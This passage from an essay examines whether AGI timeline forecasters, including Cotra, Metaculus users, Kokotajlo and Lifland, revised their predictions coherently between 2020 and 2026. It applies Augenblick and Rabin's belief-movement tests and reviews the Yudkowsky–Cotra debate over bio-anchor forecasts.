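Everything so far assumes that the forecaster trusts her future judgment. Carlsmith's counterexample is someone with a fear of flying who knows that once aboard, she will think a crash much more likely. She has no reason to adopt that estimate at home. Similarly, a forecaster who expects to get carried away by the excitement around a product launch has no reason to adopt her later estimate now. Carlsmith generally trusts his later self more, because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a matter of judgment.

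Kevin Dorst, a philosopher, disputes the rule more directly. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post that criticises his view, describes his example of a student who is undecided about two political claims. The student knows that almost everyone ends up accepting both or rejecting both, so he can expect to become more confident that the claims are either both true or both false, even though he isn't confident of that now. Dorst thinks this can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is reasonable to be unsure what to make of it. Evidence about AGI is often ambiguous in this sense. But if the student expects only to absorb the opinions of the people around him, he is more like the frightened passenger, and his expected change of mind gives him little evidence about the claims.

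People also change their minds by thinking, without new evidence. Demski stresses that his points hold even for an ideal reasoner who has already worked out everything that follows from what she knows, which actual forecasters haven't done. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, who says one in 10⁵⁰ and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. By the 1/x limit, she should have been almost certain that she would never make such a jump. But the jump didn't violate a worked-out set of beliefs, because she never had one, and Carlsmith advises people in such cases to say "oops" and adopt the better number.

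A model as complicated as Cotra's could easily need this kind of correction. If she later finds a mistake in it, that alone doesn't show that she could have predicted the revision. The case against her would be stronger if she had known of the mistake and its likely effect and kept the old date anyway.

### Testing many forecasts at once

Since a single run of revisions proves little, economists have looked for tests that use many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how much people change their minds with how much more certain they become. They measure movement by squaring each change in a credence and adding the squares. For a credence p, they measure uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.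 The forecaster who starts at 40% and may go to 45% or 20% passes:

- Expected movement: 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.010
- Uncertainty now: 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.240
- Expected uncertainty later: 0.8 × (0.45 × 0.55) + 0.2 × (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.230

Forecasters who overreact to news or forget what they learned earlier tend to move their forecasts more than this, while those who underreact tend to move them less.

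The method cannot show from one steady trend that a forecaster made a mistake. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who has a 50% chance of getting through a long campaign without a gaffe, and who wins if he does. His chances rise by a tiny amount each gaffe-free day, so if he wins, the total movement is close to zero. An observer's correct forecasts would then look suspiciously smooth. Forecasts of a quantity, such as a mean date, are even harder to judge, because unless we also know how uncertain the forecaster was, any sequence of them can be highly likely for some coherent forecaster.

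By this test, the forecasts of 3,408 volunteers on 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified, which suggests that overreaction is the more common fault. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. An AGI forecaster could therefore make too much of each week's news and too little of a decade-long trend.

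In March 2023 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum applied the test to 5,335 Metaculus questions, using the second half of each question's life. Average movement was 0.0238 and the average reduction in uncertainty was 0.0191, so movement was about 25% greater. For the 199 questions about AI, the figures were 0.0219 and 0.0144, a difference of about 50%. The gap on a typical question was small enough to be due to chance, so the analysis could not reject coherent updating. But the analysis averaged the results of thousands of separate tests, which is a weak way to judge the site as a whole.

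Even clear excess movement would not rule out sluggishness on the AI questions, because a slow rise from a low credence also counts as excess movement when it brings the forecast closer to 50%. Day-to-day changes give a more direct check, since slow forecasters should follow one rise with another. *is metaculus slow to update* found that across about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a forecast that rose one day tended to fall the next, probably because of random noise. Only the questions with the most predictions showed any momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1, and the author was not fully convinced that it was real.

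None of this is much help in judging a drift that lasts for years. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who started at 60% when the evidence justified 50%, and who then responded correctly to everything they saw. With 100 sequences of forecasts, the movement test detected the error only 6% of the time, barely more than its 5% rate of false alarms. Checking whether the average revision was zero detected it 52% of the time. Yudkowsky accuses AGI forecasters of a similar error, starting with too little credence in early arrival. Checking the average revision would test his claim better, but it requires many independent questions, and one surprising advance in AI can move the forecasts on all the AI questions together.

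## Do the forecasts of 2020 to 2026 bear out the charge?

There are too few independent AGI questions for a good statistical test, so the best remaining evidence is what forecasters have said about why they changed their dates. Some revisions respond to events that happened after the forecaster published the old date. Others come from reasoning the forecaster could have done earlier with what she already knew. Only the second kind supports Yudkowsky's charge, and it does so most strongly where the forecaster could also have predicted which way the reasoning would move her date.

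### Cotra's revision of 2022

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15%) and 60% by 2050. She listed seven reasons for earlier dates.

| Reason for an earlier date | Type |
|---|---|
| AI that automates AI research would be enough, because it would soon lead to AI that automates the rest of science | Overdue reasoning |
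| Such AI need not learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so cheaper training may suffice | Overdue reasoning |
| Scaling up language models to about the size of a brain deserves explicit weight | Overdue reasoning |
| Profitable AI attracts more research money, and AI speeds up research | Overdue reasoning |
| Deep learning kept improving with scale | News |
| Scores on some tests rose faster than forecasters had predicted | News |
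| A dollar already bought nearly ten times more computation in 2020 than she had assumed | Correction of a 2020 figure |

The first reason on her list did not depend on new evidence. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a scientist working remotely can do. She later reasoned that if people would need ten years to build such a model on their own, AI that made their research ten times faster would cut that to one year.

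The point about research money comes closest to what Yudkowsky describes. Cotra mentioned it in her 2020 report as a possible improvement to the model, and it would most likely have made her date earlier. The effect was also large. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the median moved from 2053 to 2043 when Tom Davidson added AI's effect on research to her model in 2023.

Cotra's mistake about the price of computation is weaker evidence, because she could as easily have erred in the other direction. Correcting it moves the model's date about two or three years earlier. The continued success of deep learning is an ordinary case of skew. She had given an 80% chance that 2020 methods would work at a large enough scale, so two years without a setback should have raised that figure slightly.

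The size of Cotra's revision does not show that she was incoherent. By Carlsmith's limit, someone who assigns a probability of 15% can expect, with up to a 43% chance, to raise it to 35% one day. Some of the new evidence also favored later dates. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that language models need more training data for their size than researchers had thought, which meant that Cotra's brain-sized model would take more compute to train. A reader found it odd that discovering a more efficient way to train models could delay AGI, and attributed this result to her decision to fix the model's size in advance.

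Cotra also suspected that she was revising too slowly. She wrote that a bigger change would make people think worse of her earlier judgement, and that part of her might be hoping the original date would prove right. But she also felt pressure to move her dates earlier. Most of her social circle expected AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and very rarely that they were too early.

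Cotra made her later revisions more in response to news. Around the start of 2025 she said her timelines had shortened substantially, mainly because AI agents were improving at programming tasks almost twice as fast as she had expected. In the same comment she said she had again overestimated how useful AI would be to people who don't program. In early 2026, when she was a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, she revised a set of predictions only a month after making them. According to *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*, she had again underestimated software agents.

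Her most recent reported median is early 2030, for the point at which an AI company would lose more by going back to 2020's AI than by firing all its human researchers. That milestone is easier to reach than transformative AI, so the gap between 2040 and 2030 overstates how far she has moved. Each surprise about programming gave her new information, but after two or three in the same direction she had reason to expect faster progress there.

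### Gato and the Metaculus forecast

In May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could hold a conversation, play video games and control a robot arm. The forecast date on Metaculus for a weak form of AGI promptly moved several years closer. Yudkowsky mocked the site's forecasters for needing "strange inputs" to reach conclusions they could have worked out for themselves, and said he had not changed his own view.

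Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky on the substance in the comments on Jotto999's critical post. He argued that Gato only combined components that other researchers had published over the previous few years, so the Metaculus forecast should have moved sooner. Another commenter, Zack M. Davis, suggested that Yudkowsky had concluded in 2016, when AlphaGo beat a champion Go player, that deep learning worked, and that the Metaculus forecasters reached the same conclusion six years later.

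David Johnston, who had forecast on the question, explained why Gato gave him new information. The question required one system to handle both language tasks and games. Johnston had doubted that anyone would bother to build such a system, so he expected the date to come well after the necessary abilities existed. Gato removed that doubt, and he moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026. The site's forecast had been 2042 when his was 2034.

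This is a good defence of Johnston's revision. He learned little from the announcement about what AI could do, but a lot about when somebody would meet the terms of the question. The defence can't explain the five-year drop in April, which came before Gato, and Johnston is only one of the site's forecasters.

Jotto999 mainly complained that Yudkowsky criticised forecasters whose records anyone could check while posting no checkable forecasts himself. Jotto999 thought a track record requires many predictions, stated in advance with probabilities and in terms clear enough that people will agree on the result. He compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who always warns of a recession and takes credit whenever the market falls. Even Kokotajlo, who thought Yudkowsky had better judgement about AI than Metaculus did, said Yudkowsky had barely any track record.

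Yudkowsky replied that his April question about the forecast's future was a successful prediction, because it implied another drop and one came within a month. Eli Tyre, another commenter, answered that if the forecast had not changed, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question.

A commenter, artifex, pointed out that the forecast fluctuated so much that a five-year drop at some point in three years was almost certain anyway. The site's date for general AI went from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, and later to March 2038. The forecasters may have been overreacting in both directions, which is a different fault from being slow to shorten their timelines.

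Yudkowsky made one relevant bet that anyone could score. He gave AI a 16% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Christiano gave it 8%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by two to one, but both men had thought it unlikely, and Christiano had warned that the outcome would be mostly noise.

### Forecasts that moved both ways

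Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. He and Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, have kept an unusually full record of their median forecasts for the arrival of AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

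| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
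| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland's record up to April 2025 looks like what Yudkowsky complained about. Every revision moved his date earlier, by 29 years in all. Some of his reasons were news, such as unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics tests and the release of GPT-4. But he thinks the move to 2038 may also have come from "further digesting" Cotra's 2022 update. He also thinks he moved to 2035 partly because he had been spending time with people who had shorter timelines. In 2021 he had discounted such people's views because he thought the field attracted people with short timelines.

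In July 2025 he moved his date later, after correcting errors in the group's forecasting model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. The date moved later again in November, with another version of the model. Anyone who expected at the start of 2025 that his timeline would keep getting shorter would have been right in April but wrong for the rest of the year.

Kokotajlo did roughly what Yudkowsky recommends. During 2020 he brought his median forecast forward by about twenty years, though his November figure refers to a "point of no return" that might come before AGI. For more than five years after that, his median moved both earlier and later but stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030. He made the 2020 change mostly by adjusting the inputs to Cotra's model, a method Yudkowsky considers worthless.

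Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also lengthened his timelines in 2025 and shortened them in 2026. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of what appears to be his spring 2026 forecast, reports that he raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to 30% after AI became able to complete large programming tasks whose results are easy to check. His median date for AI that outperforms top experts was then mid-2032.

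Better results on programming also led Kokotajlo and Lifland to shorten their timelines in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They track the length of programming task that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would take. They had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months, but after seeing new models and reassessing older results, Kokotajlo estimated four months and Lifland four and a half. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The new models provided new evidence, but the reassessment of older results was at least partly overdue.

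In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would be equivalent to working twenty times as fast. The extra speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. Because each input is explicit, readers can see which inputs changed when the date changes. The AI Futures Project also clarified that its dates now assume nobody deliberately slows AI down, which makes them harder to compare with older ones.

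A much larger revision followed on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cited METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments slowed down substantially. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029. They called the acceleration very unexpected, so this revision counts as a response to news, although METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

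Forecasts of more specific results also erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters had expected higher benchmark scores in 2025 than AI achieved. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at a broader set of predictions over the eighteen months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts and Todd himself had also underestimated it, while AI company leaders had slightly overestimated it. This broad underestimate is better evidence for Yudkowsky's charge than any one person's shortening timeline, but it also shows how few people foresaw the pace of progress.

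### Does Cotra's main error vindicate the argument from knowledge?

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* relies on John Crox's comparison of the forecasts with later measurements. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation. But she assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%, tripling what a given amount of computation could achieve. Effective compute, which combines the growth in computation with the improvement in algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year, against a forecast of 3.6-fold. A ten-billion-fold increase takes 18 years at the forecast rate but less than ten at the measured rate. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version of the model, it predicted AGI in 2030.

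Yudkowsky was right about the direction of this error, but it is less clear how much of it Cotra could have avoided. The image recognition study she started from implied improvement of only about 68% a year. Lowering that figure to 30% was a mistake, because later research found that harder tasks leave more room for improvement and so see faster progress. But her adjustment accounts for only about a third of the gap between 30% and 200%, measured by ratios. The rest came from the study, which was the only recent one she knew of. She had also said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

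By August 2022, some researchers thought algorithms were improving much faster than Cotra had assumed. A reader of her update asked whether she still used her old rate, because newer data suggested that efficiency was doubling every year. None of her seven reasons for moving her median ten years was a straightforward increase in that rate, so she had not fixed what turned out to be her largest mistake.

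This supports a rival explanation from a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, that social pressure may have more or less settled the date in advance. If Cotra had chosen a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the answer sounding reasonable. The commenter pointed to her remark that the 2022 changes came mostly from thinking and talking to people, and asked why those changes should have followed the prevailing mood.

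Alexander appears to have replied that he had considered this and become less convinced, because Cotra had only one good study of algorithms to work from and most of her other inputs proved accurate. The commenter answered that her 2022 list showed how many other inputs she could have changed. The explanation is hard to test, as the commenter admitted. People who talk to each other may also change their minds together because they are hearing the same good arguments.

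### How the 2021 dialogue's predictions turned out

Yudkowsky's more specific predictions did worse than his view that Cotra's date was too late. He expected models to level off soon after GPT-3, but models built on the same foundations progressed from tasks that take people seconds to tasks that take hours. Besides enlarging the models, developers added training by trial and error and let them reason at length before answering, so Yudkowsky could say that scaling alone was not enough. But Alexander judged that these changes did not amount to a new paradigm.

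He was also wrong to dismiss mixture-of-experts, which became a common design for large language models, including Google's Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek's V3. But it saves computation by using only part of the network for each piece of text, so its success fits his broader claim that researchers would find more efficient methods.

His either-or argument for AGI before 2050 did better. Alexander judged it "basically on the mark", with deep learning succeeding quickly.

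### Yudkowsky's claim in December 2025

In December 2025 Yudkowsky wrote that the dialogue was "clearly correct in retrospect" but had barely affected Open Philanthropy. He accused the organisation of letting bad timelines control its funding and asked anyone who knew more to correct him.

Several commenters disputed the charge. One wrote that many of the organisation's staff had expected AGI in less than thirty years, and that most of its AI safety funding had probably gone to work aimed at earlier or more dangerous scenarios. A contributor to Davidson's model said its basic argument already existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Another commenter asked how an organisation could be hopelessly broken if it took only two years to make a large correction in the right direction.

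Others compared Cotra's report with the alternatives at the time. She had expected a billion-dollar training run by 2025, while superforecasters asked in 2022 expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. Relative to those forecasts, her report pushed readers towards earlier dates.

One critic doubted that Cotra's dates looked worse in hindsight than Yudkowsky's own. Yudkowsky had bet Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which the critic read as a median of late 2028. The critic expected such dates to prove much too early, but the forecasts of November 2026 make that view look weaker. Yudkowsky replied that his main message to Cotra had been that neither of them knew, and that he had called her dates too late only because people insisted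 that he name a direction.

He also rejected Kokotajlo's use of Cotra's model. He asked why, if the model could give either 2030 or 2050, Kokotajlo didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo agreed that people often fit models to their intuitions, but said that working through Cotra's inputs had changed his own mind.
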